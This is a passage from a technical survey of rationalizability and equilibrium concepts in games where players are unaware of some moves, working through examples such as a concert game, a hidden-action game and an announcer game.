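The "if" in the definition of B(k+1) produces the forward induction. If a player observes a move that fits some strategies in S(2) but none in S(3), the requirement for B(4) doesn't apply at her information set. But B(4) lies inside B(3), so she must still explain the move by a strategy in S(2). In general, she explains what she sees with a strategy from the highest S(k) that can account for it. If even S(1) cannot, she may believe anything consistent with the move. The unaware decision maker in the expert's story is in this position when she hears the message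 "1".

Each round also gives its own prediction. If we think players are rational but do not reason about whether others are, we predict S(1), and S(2) adds one step of that reasoning.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that the sets S(k) never grow from one round to the next and that, in every finite game, at least one strategy for each player survives all the rounds. The proof starts with a belief system that gives positive probability to every strategy consistent with each of a player's earliest information sets. Bayes' rule then supplies all her later beliefs, so B(1) is not empty. For any belief system in B(k), we can build a strategy in S(k) by starting at the player's last information sets and working backwards, choosing a best move at each. This works because of condition I3, under which every later information set that a player can foresee lies in the tree she sees now. Players can then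 form beliefs in the next round about the strategies that survived this one. Since there are finitely many strategies, the eliminations eventually stop with some strategies remaining.

So strong rationalizability always gives a prediction, though not always a precise one. It can be very precise in ordinary games where players see every earlier move and never face ties between payoffs. There it leads to the same play as backward induction, but the surviving strategies may differ from the backward-induction ones at points that play never reaches.

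### Solving the concert game

In the concert game, player I has 36 strategies and player II has six. If they meet, their payoffs are 3 and 1 at Bach, 1 and 3 at Stravinsky, and 2 and 6 at Mozart. If player II goes to Mozart alone, he gets 4 and player I gets 0. In every other case, both get 0.

In round one, player II goes to the Mozart concert if player I tells him about it, because he gets at least 4 there and at most 3 anywhere else. If she doesn't tell him, he knows of only two concerts, Bach and Stravinsky. Let q be the probability he gives to her going to Bach. His expected payoff is then q from Bach and 3(1 − q) from Stravinsky, so he goes to Bach only if q is at least 3/4. Nothing yet restricts q, so he could choose either concert. This leaves two of his six strategies: Mozart if she tells him and Bach if she doesn't, or Mozart if she tells him and Stravinsky if she doesn't.

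If player I keeps quiet and goes to Mozart, she is certain to be alone and gets 0, whereas she can always expect at least 3/4 from the better of the other two concerts. Round one therefore removes her six strategies that combine silence with Mozart, which leaves 30.

**Round two.** Player I now expects player II to go to Mozart if she tells him. Telling him is therefore worth 2 to her if she goes there too, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability she gives to an unaware player II going to Bach. Silence is then worth 3p if she goes to Bach and 1 − p if she goes to Stravinsky. Since 1 − p is never more than 1, keeping quiet and going to Stravinsky is always worse than telling him, and round two removes it. She is left with a choice between 3p and 2. She tells him if p is below 2/3, keeps quiet if p is above 2/3, and may do either if p is exactly 2/3. (The 2009 working paper puts the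 bound for silence at 1/2, but at p = 1/2 silence is worth only 1.5.)

Nothing changes in **round three**. Player I has 12 strategies left, or six under the local test, but they contain only two plans for the full game: tell Player II and go to Mozart, or keep quiet and go to Bach. Player II still has both of his strategies. The three possible outcomes are therefore that she tells him and they meet at Mozart, she keeps quiet and they meet at Bach, or she keeps quiet and goes to Bach while he goes to Stravinsky.

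Strong rationalizability doesn't determine whether player I tells player II, because it doesn't determine p. Silence is better for her only if she thinks it more than two thirds likely that he is at least three quarters sure of finding her at Bach. The two-concert game gives him no reason to be so sure. If she thinks he is equally likely to go to either concert, she should tell him. Only evidence from outside the game, such as a habit of going to Bach together, would justify her silence.

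### When he knows what she has refused

In the earlier version, player II knows about the Mozart concert but needs player I's car to get there. The payoffs and the order of moves are the same, but there is only one tree. Player II's information set after player I keeps the car therefore lies in that tree, and he can see that she might have lent it to him.

| Round | Concert game | Car version |
|---|---|---|
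| **1** | II goes to Mozart if I tells him; I never goes there after silence | II goes to Mozart if he has the car; I never goes there after keeping it |
| **2** | I never goes to Stravinsky after silence | I never goes to Stravinsky after keeping the car |
| **3** | No change | II goes to Bach if I keeps the car |
| **4** | No change | I keeps the car |

The games are alike for the first two rounds. In the car version, forward induction then leaves only one outcome, in which she keeps the car and they meet at Bach, because she goes to Bach in every remaining strategy that explains why she kept the car.

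In the concert game, player I also goes to Bach whenever she keeps quiet. This is settled after round two, just as in the car version. But player II can't use this fact. He sees the lower tree, so his belief is about what her strategy prescribes in that tree, where she never had anything to tell him. Her strategy specifies that choice separately from her choice after silence in the full game, and both Bach and Stravinsky survive every round for the lower tree.

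Player I would therefore be better off if player II knew about the Mozart concert and she could stop him from going. She would get 3 for certain, instead of choosing between 2 and a gamble on 3. But reaching this result takes four rounds, and she can rely on it only if she expects him to follow the argument as far as round three. Most of Nagel's guessers didn't seem to go that far.

The car version also shows where the two tests of rationality differ. Under the usual test, a surviving strategy in which she keeps the car and goes to Bach may still specify "Stravinsky" for the case in which she had lent it. The test does not cover that case because her own choice rules it out. Under the local test, the strategy must specify "Mozart" there, although the play is the same under both tests.

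### Removing strategies across several trees

Deleting strictly dominated strategies from the payoff table is enough when everyone moves once, at the same time, but in games played over time it can fail to eliminate strategies that are strictly worse once play is under way. In the concert game, player II's strategies include "Bach whether or not she tells me" and "Mozart if she tells me, Bach if she doesn't". The two do equally well against any strategy in which player I keeps quiet, so neither strictly dominates the other. Against strategies in which she tells him, the second is always strictly better.

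A strategy is conditionally dominated if, given that play has reached a certain information set, it is worse than another strategy or a random mixture of others. Shimoji and Watson (1998) proved that, in ordinary games, deleting conditionally dominated strategies round by round leaves exactly the strongly rationalizable ones. Schipper's *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (2011, last revised April 2026) extends this result to games with unaware players.

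The extension needs one table for each tree, with that tree's partial strategies as its rows and columns, and a new rule for moving between tables. Schipper explains the rule with a game that first appeared in the 2009 paper by Heifetz and colleagues, which this report calls the hidden-action game. The moves are the same as in the concert game, but the payoffs are different, and the concert names are best treated as labels. Player I again chooses the row.

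| | Bach | Stravinsky | Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Mozart** | 4, 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 6 |

If she keeps quiet, player II sees only the four cells in the top left corner, which make up the lower tree.

In those four cells, Bach gives player II 1 and Stravinsky gives him 0 whatever player I does, so Bach strictly dominates Stravinsky in the lower tree. An analyst who looked only at the table for the full game, however, would never delete the strategy "Mozart if she tells me, Stravinsky if she doesn't". If player I keeps quiet and goes to Mozart, that strategy gives player II 3, while "Mozart if she tells me, Bach if she doesn't" gives him 0.

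But player II doesn't see the full table when he makes this choice. If player I has kept quiet, player II chooses in the lower tree, where Stravinsky is the worse concert for him. Player I knows this and shouldn't expect him to go there. So when we delete a partial strategy from the table for a less expressive tree, we must also delete every fuller strategy that contains it from the tables for more expressive trees. Deleting Stravinsky from the lower table removes three of player II's six strategies in the upper table, including the one that looked sensible.

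With this rule added, a strategy is conditionally strictly dominated if the strategy itself, or any part of it that covers a less expressive tree the player may come to see, is strictly dominated at one of her information sets. This means that another strategy or a mixture gives her a higher payoff whatever the others do, counting only the combinations of surviving strategies in the table for that tree that bring play to the information set. The whole strategy is then deleted, even if only a part of it is dominated. Schipper proves that in every finite game with unawareness, the strategies that survive k rounds of this deletion are exactly those in S(k), for every k.

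Schipper's proof uses a lemma of Pearce's, by which a strategy that no mixture strictly dominates must be a best reply to some belief. Applying the lemma at each information set gives separate beliefs, which may not be consistent with Bayes' rule. To make them consistent, Schipper keeps the player's earliest belief in each tree and derives her later beliefs from it as play goes on. He uses the separately found beliefs only at points she had been certain play would not reach. The strategy stays rational because any later change that would help her under the new beliefs would already have been an improvement under her earlier belief.

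The theorem is useful in practice when there are more than two players, because checking for dominance is usually a smaller problem than finding a belief that justifies a strategy. We search only over mixtures of the player's own strategies, instead of over probabilities for all combinations of the opponents' strategies.

It also shows a limit on what payoff tables can represent. Kohlberg and Mertens argued in 1986 that the table of an ordinary game contains everything that matters strategically. Shimoji and Watson's result supports their claim, because it can be stated using only the table. Schipper's version also needs the game trees, because the full table for the hidden-action game doesn't show that player II makes one of his two choices while seeing only four cells.

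### Why player I stays silent

We can now solve the hidden-action game. In round one, player II's only remaining strategy is to go to Mozart if player I tells him and to Bach if she doesn't. Whatever he does, Mozart gives player I a higher payoff than either other concert, so she goes there whether or not she has told him.

In round two, she keeps quiet because that gives her 4, while telling him would give her 2. She goes to Mozart and he goes to Bach, where he gets 0. He would have got 6 if she had told him.

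The rule for deleting strategies across trees affects this result. If we left "Mozart if she tells me, Stravinsky if she doesn't" in the upper table, player I could be certain that an unaware player II would go to Stravinsky. Silence would then be worth 2, the same as telling him, so telling him would survive. She can be sure of getting 4 by staying silent only because he sees Stravinsky as the worse concert.

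Player II doesn't know that he or Player I could go to Mozart. In the lower tree she can only choose between Bach and Stravinsky, and since he is going to Bach, he expects her to go there too and expects a payoff of 1. More rounds of reasoning don't make him any less confident of this, because every round takes place in the game he sees.

By comparison, suppose the payoffs are the same but he knows about the Mozart concert and needs her car. If she keeps it, he realizes that she will go to Mozart, which is her best choice in any case, so he goes to Stravinsky, where he gets 3 instead of 0. Player I gets 2 whether she keeps the car or lends it, so strong rationalizability allows both.

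In the concert game, the car version has one outcome and unawareness allows several, while the reverse is true in the hidden-action game. Schipper concludes that having no conception of a move is different from being unable to make it, but neither always leads to a sharper prediction. In the concert game, player I would like player II to know what she has refused him, because he can then work out where she is going, whereas in the hidden-action game she gains because he can't work this out.

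### What the players must believe

An analyst can calculate the rounds, but they describe actual players only if those players hold certain beliefs about one another. Game theorists have identified these beliefs for ordinary games, using the idea of strong belief. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) explains that a player strongly believes something if she keeps believing it until the evidence is inconsistent with it.

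Strong rationalizability describes players who are rational and have common strong belief in rationality. Each player strongly believes that the others are rational, strongly believes that they are rational *and* strongly believe their opponents are rational, and so on, with each step corresponding to another round of elimination. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) established this for finite games, and *Interactive Epistemology in Simple Dynamic Games with a Continuum of Strategies* (Battigalli, Beneduci and Tebaldi, 2018) extends it to a class of infinite games.

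A belief in rationality held only at the start of the game would be too weak. Suppose player II is certain that player I will lend him her car, but she keeps it. If he believed in her rationality only at the start, he could now abandon that belief and think that she will go anywhere. Strong belief requires him to keep believing she is rational, since a rational player might well keep the car and go to Bach.

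The meaning of common strong belief is less obvious when the players don't have the same game in mind. In *An epistemic analysis of dynamic games with unawareness*, Guarino (2020) constructs a model that contains every coherent infinite hierarchy of beliefs (what a player believes, what she believes others believe, and so on) for players who may be unaware of parts of the game and may be surprised. He then uses strong belief to characterize strong rationalizability as Heifetz and colleagues define it.

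The model needs to be this large because strong belief depends on which explanations of a move the model includes. If the modeler left out some hierarchies, a move might look irrational only because the belief that would justify it was missing from the model. A player would then give up her belief in the other's rationality too easily.

In the concert game, these conditions do not require player II to know about the Mozart concert. Player I must believe that player II is rational in the game he sees. In the lower tree, player II must believe that player I is rational, but he imagines a player I who has never heard of a third concert. Both players can therefore reason correctly about each other's rationality even though player II is wrong about what player I can do.

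In games where all players move once, at the same time, nobody observes a surprising move, so ordinary common belief in rationality is enough. *Common belief in rationality in games with unawareness?* (Perea, 2022) studies these games. Players have beliefs about each other's choices and views, where a player's view is the set of choices she is aware of. Perea considers two cases. In the first, the analyst specifies only which views are possible. In the second, the analyst also fixes what each player believes about the others' views, what she believes they believe, and so on. For each case, Perea gives a repeated elimination procedure that finds the choices a player with a given view can rationally make.

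The difference matters in Feinberg's game, where Alice and Bob both know the whole table but Alice thinks Bob has never thought of her third move, a3. Bob's best replies are b2 to a1, b1 to a2, and b3 to a3. If we fix the players' beliefs about who sees what as in Feinberg's story, Bob knows that Alice has thought of a3. With a3 available, a1 is never a best reply for her, so he expects a2 or a3 and chooses b1 or b3. If we know only that each player sees either the whole table or the table without a3, Bob might believe that Alice has not thought of a3. An Alice unaware of a3 could reasonably play a1, hoping for b2, so b2 also becomes a rational choice for Bob.

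## Rationalizability for cautious players

A defect of strong rationalizability is that it can allow a player to tell another about a new move even when doing so cannot help her and may hurt her. Suppose player I can tell player II about a move he has never thought of. If she keeps quiet, each gets 5. If she tells him, he can carry on as before, and each still gets 5, or he can make the new move, which gives him 5 and her −100. Strong rationalizability allows her to tell him because he is indifferent between his two moves and she may be certain that he won't make the new one. Schipper gives this kind of disclosure as the reason for wanting a more cautious concept.

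*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) defines prudent rationalizability, which requires a player to give positive probability to every surviving strategy of her opponents that is consistent with what she has seen. If player I gives the new move any positive probability, she expects less than 5 from telling player II, and telling is eliminated in the first round.

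Heifetz and colleagues quote an anonymous referee's argument for why players should be cautious. In an equilibrium, players might have learned from experience what the others never do. Players who only reason about each other have no such experience, so it is hard to justify ruling a strategy out completely. They may also be unaware of parts of the game where an opponent's odd-looking strategy has a purpose, but this is a reason for caution only if they suspect that they are missing something.

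### The full-support requirement

A belief has full support on a set of strategies if it gives positive probability to each of them and none to any others. Let P(0) contain all of a player's strategies. For k ≥ 1, the procedure runs as follows:

- C(k) contains the belief systems that meet one requirement at each information set. If some of the opponents' strategies in P(k−1) allow play to get there, the player's belief must have full support on those strategies.
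- P(k) contains every strategy in P(k−1) that is rational at all the player's information sets for at least one belief system in C(k).

If no strategy in P(k−1) leads to an information set, the player's belief there is unrestricted. Her behavior there is still limited to what earlier rounds allowed, because P(k) is a subset of P(k−1). Heifetz and colleagues prove that in every finite game at least one strategy survives for each player.

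Full support is a weak requirement in one respect, because the probabilities can be arbitrarily small. In the concert game, player I must now give some weight to both concerts an unaware player II might attend. But her probability that he will go to Bach can still be above or below two thirds, so caution doesn't settle whether she should tell him about Mozart.

A cautious player also considers only the strategies he can conceive of. In the hidden-action game, however cautious player II is about Bach and Stravinsky, he will still go to Bach and get 0.

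### The announcer game

Prudent rationalizability is much more powerful in a variant of an example from Ozbay (2007). A chance move selects one of four distributions over states 1, 2 and 3. Three of the distributions each make a different state certain, and the fourth makes all three equally likely. An announcer learns the distribution but not the state. A decision maker then chooses left, middle or right. Their interests coincide, so each number in the table is the payoff to both.

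| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **State 2** | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **State 3** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the three states are equally likely, left and middle are each worth 5/3 and right is worth 2.

At first the decision maker has thought only of state 1. Before she chooses, the announcer can mention state 2, state 3, both or neither, but he cannot tell her the distribution. If he mentions only state 2, she considers three possibilities: state 1 is certain, state 2 is certain, or each has probability one half. She also realizes that he knows which is true.

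In round one, if the decision maker hears nothing, she is sure of state 1 and chooses left. If she hears only of state 3, left is better than right in state 1 and equally good in state 3. She would choose right only if she were certain of state 3, and caution rules that out, so she chooses left again.

If she hears only of state 2 and gives it probability q, her expected payoff is 3(1 − q) from left, 5q from middle and 2 from right. Left is best if q is below 1/3, right if it is between 1/3 and 2/5, and middle if it is above 2/5. Nothing restricts q yet, so all three choices survive. They also survive if she hears of both states.

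In round two, the announcer now expects her to choose left if he says nothing or mentions only state 3. If he mentions state 2, alone or with state 3, he must give positive probability to each of her three choices.

- When state 1 is certain, silence gives 3 for sure. Mentioning state 2 might lead her to choose middle or right, so he doesn't.
- When state 3 is certain, silence gives 2 for sure. Mentioning state 2 might lead to middle, which is worth 0, so again he doesn't.
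- When state 2 is certain, silence gives 0. Any announcement that includes state 2 gives him some chance of 5 or 2.
- When all three are equally likely, silence gives 5/3. An announcement that includes state 2 gives at least that, and 2 if she chooses right.

In the last two cases he therefore mentions state 2, but he may or may not add state 3.

In round three, suppose the decision maker has heard only of state 2. She imagines an announcer who also knows of only two states. By the same reasoning, he would have kept quiet if state 1 were certain. State 2 must therefore be either certain or as likely as state 1, so q is at least one half and she chooses middle.

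If she has heard of both new states, she can see the whole game. She concludes that either state 2 is certain or all three states are equally likely. Left is worth at most 5/3 to her, so she no longer considers it. Right is best if she gives the first possibility a probability below 1/10, and middle is best if she gives it more.

In round four, he mentions state 2 alone if it is certain, because that now guarantees a payoff of 5, while mentioning both states might lead her to choose right. If all three states are equally likely, he mentions both, because that might lead her to choose right, for a payoff of 2, while mentioning state 2 alone leads her to choose middle, for a payoff of 5/3.

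**Round five.** The decision maker who hears of both states now knows that all three are equally likely, and she chooses right.

| Announcement | When the announcer makes it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | State 1 or state 3 is certain | Left |
| **State 2** | State 2 is certain | Middle |
| **State 3** | State 1 or state 3 is certain | Left |
| **Both** | All three are equally likely | Right |

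In the proof by Heifetz and colleagues, she settles on right in round three. That is too early, because an announcer who knows that state 2 is certain can still reasonably mention both states in round two. Their final answer is correct, and Ozbay's own equilibrium concept selects the same strategy for her.

The middle column shows what an analyst can infer from each announcement. The decision maker can infer less, because she reasons in the tree she sees. After hearing of state 2 alone, she still thinks states 1 and 2 might be equally likely. After hearing of state 3 alone, she can't rule out any of the three distributions she considers, because an announcer who expects left either way has no reason to prefer speaking or keeping quiet. She still makes the best choice for the true distribution in every case.

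Without caution, the first step of this reasoning fails. An announcer who knows that state 1 is certain could mention state 2 because he is sure the decision maker will choose left anyway. She could take hearing of state 2 as a sign that state 1 is certain, and so choose left. Each belief justifies the other, and strong rationalizability cannot rule out either. It leaves 18 of her 81 strategies, whereas prudent rationalizability leaves one.

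### When caution spoils the explanation

In the announcer game, caution helps the decision maker explain why she was told something. In other games, the only good explanation of a move is that the player who made it was careless. Heifetz and colleagues show this with an ordinary game, in which both players know every move.

Player 1 can choose a, which ends the game and gives each player 6. Or she can choose b or c, and player 2 then chooses d, e or f without seeing which of the two she chose. The payoffs that matter are these:

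- After b, d gives each player 5, while f gives her 10 and him 0.
- After c, e gives each player 6, while f gives both 0.
- The two remaining combinations, b with e and c with d, give each player 3 or 4.

Player 2 never has a reason to choose f. Under strong rationalizability, player 1 can be certain of this, and then b gives her at most 5, which is worse than the 6 she gets from a. But c also gives her 6 if he chooses e. If player 2 gets to move, he concludes that she chose c and responds with e. The two surviving strategy pairs are (a, e) and (c, e).

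A cautious player 1 cannot be certain that player 2 will choose e. Round one therefore removes c, which gives her 6 if he chooses e and less otherwise. It keeps b, which is her best choice if she thinks f likely enough. Player 2 can now explain her move only by supposing that she chose b in the hope that he would foolishly choose f. His best reply to b is d. She expects him to choose d or e, and b gives her less than 6 against either, so she chooses a. The only prudent pair is (a, d).

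Both concepts predict that player 1 might choose a, but their predictions of what player 2 would do if she didn't are completely different. He can think either that she understood him well but was careless, or that she was careful but misjudged him. Heifetz and colleagues find both answers sensible and doubt that a single definition of rationalizability can adequately capture both caution and the explanation of past moves. Prudent rationalizability always gives caution priority.

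Level-k reasoning does not consistently favor either concept. Schipper and Zhou study another game where the two concepts leave entirely different strategies. Level-k players who start from uniform beliefs end up with the cautious strategies in that game. In a variant where each concept leaves the same strategies as before, the level-k players end up with the strongly rationalizable ones instead.

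Giving priority to caution can also have an odd effect on predictions about later moves. Suppose player 1 can stay out, which gives her 10 and player 2 nothing. If she goes in, player 2 has three moves:

- If he accepts, she gets 10 and he gets 5.
- If he wrecks the deal, both get 0.
- If he passes, she can keep 10 and leave him nothing, or give him 10 and keep nothing.

Going in is careless, because she cannot gain by it and he might wreck the deal, so only staying out survives round one. If she goes in anyway, none of her surviving strategies explains it, and player 2 may believe anything about what she will do next. He may believe that she would give him the 10, so both passing and accepting survive. Heifetz and colleagues call passing nonsensical. Going in shows that she is careless, but not that she would give up 10.

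Pearce had already seen the problem in 1984. His cautious version of extensive-form rationalizability runs the ordinary procedure to its end, adds one round with full-support beliefs, and repeats the whole sequence. This eliminates passing, but Pearce was not satisfied with it because of the following game. Player 1 can take 5 for each player, or let player 2 choose between 5 for each and 0 for each. The ordinary procedure first removes player 2's choice of 0. By the cautious round, player 1 no longer considers that choice possible, so letting player 2 choose looks as safe as taking the 5. Prudent rationalizability requires caution from the start, so it eliminates letting player 2 choose.

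Asheim and Perea proposed another solution in 2005. Their players always expect the highest possible degree of rationality from others in the future, even from someone who has already made a mistake. This restores sensible expectations about later moves, but the others can then infer less from a player's past behavior about what she will do next.

### Weak dominance when players see different games

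In ordinary games, iterated admissibility is a simpler way to find the prudent strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is better against at least one of the opponents' strategies. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy or mixture of strategies weakly dominates it. Iterated admissibility removes all the inadmissible strategies, then all those that have become inadmissible among the rest, and so on.

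Another lemma of Pearce's connects admissibility with caution by showing that a strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best reply to some full-support belief. A player who gives every case some weight will not choose a strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better. A result by Brandenburger and Friedenberg extends this to games played over time. In ordinary games, iterated admissibility in the payoff table gives the same strategies as prudent rationalizability at every round of elimination, so the analyst can ignore the game tree.

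With unaware players, ignoring the tree can give the wrong answer. Schipper shows this with the hidden-action game, where player II chooses between Bach and Stravinsky if player I doesn't mention Mozart. Suppose we apply iterated admissibility separately to the full table and the two-concert table. In the full table, round one leaves player II with two strategies, "Mozart if she tells me, Bach if she doesn't" and "Mozart if she tells me, Stravinsky if she doesn't". It leaves player I with only strategies that take her to Mozart.

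In round two, player II's strategy with Stravinsky weakly dominates his strategy with Bach. The two strategies do equally well if she tells him, but if she keeps quiet and goes to Mozart, Stravinsky gives him 3 and Bach gives him 0. The procedure therefore removes the strategy with Bach, which is the only one that a rational but unaware player II would follow.

The separate procedure fails because it tests the player's choice after silence in a table for a tree he doesn't see. Schipper therefore tests each partial strategy in the table for the tree the player does see, and deletes strategies across trees using the same rule as for strict dominance. This removes Stravinsky in round one, before it can displace Bach.

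Schipper proves that the strategies that survive k rounds are exactly those in P(k). The same strategies survive k rounds of iterated conditional weak dominance, a finer procedure that also takes into account what the player has learned within her tree. An analyst can therefore ignore what players have observed about earlier moves, but still has to account for what they are aware of.

### Does caution only narrow the outcomes?

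When all players move once, at the same time, adding caution can only remove strategies, so every iteratively admissible strategy is also rationalizable. This can fail in games played over time. In the game with (a, d), strong rationalizability rules out player 2's only prudent strategy. But it still allows the prudent play, in which player 1 ends the game with a. Perhaps caution can change what players would do at points that play never reaches, but cannot lead to new outcomes.

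Heifetz and colleagues claimed this in 2009, when they introduced prudent rationalizability. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011) stated it as a theorem, with a proof, in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*. The proof covered only the moves that players might make at points play could reach, rather than their full strategies, and was meant to show by induction that caution never adds to those moves.

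Heifetz and colleagues withdrew the theorem in the version published in 2021. They explain that Chen and Micali's *The Order Independence of Iterated Dominance in Extensive Games* made them aware of further subtleties. Chen and Micali had shown that removing conditionally dominated strategies in different orders can leave very different sets of strategies, although the sets lead to the same outcomes. Heifetz and colleagues still believed their claim but now called it a conjecture, because "a fully satisfactory proof has been eluding us so far".

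Catonini (2024) disproves the conjecture in *Iterated Admissibility does not Refine Extensive-form Rationalizability*, showing that iterated admissibility can lead to outcomes that strong rationalizability excludes. The result is for ordinary games, where prudent rationalizability coincides with iterated admissibility. Ordinary games are a special case of games with unawareness, so Schipper concludes that caution does not always narrow the set of outcomes in games with unawareness either.

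An analyst therefore cannot find the strongly rationalizable outcomes first and then treat caution as a further filter, because cautious players may reach an outcome outside that set. She has to solve the game again from the beginning. The old claim does hold in ordinary games where players see every earlier move and payoffs have no ties. For these games, Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, proves that strong rationalizability and iterated weak dominance lead to the same play. However, the disclosures that motivate caution often involve ties, such as the one between player I's certain 5 from silence and her hoped-for 5 from speaking.

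### Doubts smaller than any number

It is hard to say what a prudent player believes, because a belief that is acceptable in one round of prudent rationalizability may have been unacceptable in an earlier round. Under strong rationalizability, a belief that is acceptable in one round was also acceptable in every earlier round. In round one of the announcer game, a decision maker who hears of state 2 must give positive probability to an announcer who mentions it when state 1 is certain. In round three she must give that announcer probability zero. No ordinary belief meets both requirements, although the same choice, middle, survives both rounds.

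De Vito's *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) solves this problem with infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A player can then consider a strategy possible and still think another one infinitely more likely. In the game where player 1 can take 6, she can give d the probability 1 − ε − ε², e the probability ε and f the probability ε², where ε is an infinitesimal. She then rules nothing out, but she thinks f, which was removed in round one, is infinitely less likely than e, which lasted until round two, and e infinitely less likely than d. These beliefs make a her best choice, and they are acceptable in every round.

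De Vito's central idea is c-strong belief, a cautious form of strong belief. A player cautiously believes in a set of strategies if she thinks each strategy in the set is infinitely more likely than all the strategies outside it combined. She c-strongly believes in the set if she cautiously believes in it at the start and continues to do so until the evidence rules out every strategy in it. To survive n rounds, a strategy must be a best reply to beliefs that meet this condition for the set left by each earlier round.

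Players must c-strongly believe in all the sets, not just the latest one. Suppose a player thinks every strategy in a small set is infinitely more likely than any other strategy. She may still think some of the remaining strategies in a larger set containing it are no more likely than strategies outside the larger set. She then c-strongly believes in the small set but not in the larger one. If play later rules out the small set, she need not look for an explanation in the larger one. With c-strong belief in all the sets, she always explains a surprising move by the highest degree of cautious rationality consistent with it.

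De Vito proves that this procedure gives the same strategies as prudent rationalizability in every round. Cautious players therefore look for the best explanation of a move, as players do under strong rationalizability, but they rank the explanations differently. When player 2 explains why player 1 didn't take her 6, strong rationalizability ranks c above b, because c survives every round and b survives only the first. Caution reverses this ranking, because b then survives the first round and c survives none. In De Vito's reading, player 2 doesn't doubt that player 1 is cautious, so he would rather think that she misjudged him than that she took a risk for nothing.

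De Vito's proofs cover ordinary games, but he notes that they extend to games with unawareness. He has not yet completed the next step, a model like Guarino's of what cautious players believe about each other's beliefs.

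## Equilibrium concepts and whether surprise undermines them

Neither kind of rationalizability settles whether player I should tell player II about the Mozart concert. If she keeps quiet, her payoff depends on which of the two remaining concerts he chooses, and both choices survive every round. Equilibrium also requires her belief about his choice to be correct. If he would go to Bach, she keeps quiet, and if he would go to Stravinsky, she tells him. That still leaves two possibilities, but it rules out her keeping quiet and ending up alone at the Bach concert.

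Equilibrium appeals to economists mainly because it gives sharper predictions. It also lets them keep familiar tools, such as existence theorems and refinements that remove implausible equilibria. Several theorists have therefore extended Nash equilibrium to games with unaware players.

### A strategy for each view of the game

The ordinary definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't work when players are unaware of some moves, as Halpern and Rêgo show with a game between A and B. A moves first. If she goes down, the game ends and each player gets 1. If she goes across, B can go across, which gives A 0 and B 2, or down, which gives A 2 and B 3. In one Nash equilibrium, A goes across and B goes down. But if A has never thought of B's move down, she expects to get 0 from going across, so she goes down. A can't respond to B's equilibrium strategy because it uses a move she can't consider.

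Halpern and Rêgo give a player a separate strategy for each game she might believe she is playing. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies must be a best reply, under that game's payoffs, to the strategies the others use in that game. One person with two possible views of the game thus counts as two players, because she can't prepare for a change of view she doesn't foresee, and she can't undo her earlier moves once it happens.

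Now suppose both players know all the moves, but A thinks with probability p that B is unaware that he can go down. There are four strategies to find, and three equilibria in pure strategies:

| Player and view | p below 1/2 | p above 1/2 | Any p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, unsure what B has thought of** | Across | Down | Down |
| **A, as an unaware B imagines her** | Down | Down | Down |
| **B, aware that he can go down** | Down | Down | Across |
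| **B, unaware of it** | Across | Across | Across |

The last column is suspicious because an aware B plans to go across, although going down would give him 3 instead of 2. The plan doesn't lower his payoff, because A goes down and he never has to carry it out, but she goes down only because she expects him to follow it.

Ordinary Nash equilibria can rest on empty threats of this kind too. One defence of these equilibria is to imagine that each player leaves a computer program to play for him, so he can't go back on his threat. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that this defence fails when awareness can change. A player who discovers new moves has to write a new program, and he can then drop the threat.

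They therefore extend sequential equilibrium, a refinement that requires a best reply at every information set, including those that play never reaches. At an unreached information set, the player's belief about earlier moves must be the limit of the beliefs that would follow if everyone occasionally made mistakes, as those mistakes become vanishingly rare. This removes the last column, because an aware B would go down if he had to choose.

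Proving that such an equilibrium always exists is harder than for generalized Nash equilibrium, where Halpern and Rêgo could join all the views into one ordinary game and use its equilibria. Some sequential equilibria of the joined game make no sense. Rêgo and Halpern's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which A can also escape, which gives her 5 and ends the game. She escapes, and B never expects to move. If he does have to move, in the joined game he can believe that he is in a view other than his own. His payoff there is zero whatever he does, so cooperating is as good as defecting, even though defecting is strictly better in the game he believes he is playing. Rêgo and Halpern fix this by requiring players to give probability only to points they consider possible, and they prove that an equilibrium of this restricted kind always exists.

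Another of their examples concerns whether a player should reveal what she is aware of. Player 1 wrongly thinks that player 2 is unaware of player 1's move L. She plays L, expecting player 2 to act as an unaware player would. But player 2 is ready for L, so player 1 gets −10 and player 2 gets −1. If player 2 could show that she knows about L, player 1 would choose a different move that gives each of them 1. But if player 2's payoff of −1 were 3 instead, she would prefer to leave player 1 mistaken.

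### Where the sharper predictions come from

Generalized Nash equilibrium is less restrictive than it looks, because the analyst can choose the players' views. For games in which everyone moves once, at the same time, Rêgo and Halpern prove that the pure strategies in a combination are all rationalizable exactly when players use that combination in a generalized Nash equilibrium of some suitably built collection of views.

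In the example of Ann and Ben, Ann plays Top because Ben plays Left in the game she takes to be real. That Ben plays Left because Ann plays Middle in the game he takes to be real. That Ann plays Middle because she believes Ben plays Centre, and that Ben plays Centre because he believes Ann plays Top, as in the first step. All four views contain every move and differ only in what the players believe about each other. The result is a generalized equilibrium, although Top and Left are not an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

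Feinberg's extended Nash equilibrium, defined in *Games with Unawareness*, rules this out by requiring the same behavior in any two views that represent the same game and the same perceptions of it. If every player is fully aware, there is only one view and the extended equilibria are the ordinary ones, so Ann and Ben toss coins again.

The requirement also has an effect when players misjudge each other's awareness. In Feinberg's example, Alice wrongly thinks Bob is unaware of her move a3. Rationalizability then allows four outcomes, because she may play a2 or a3 and he may play b1 or b3.

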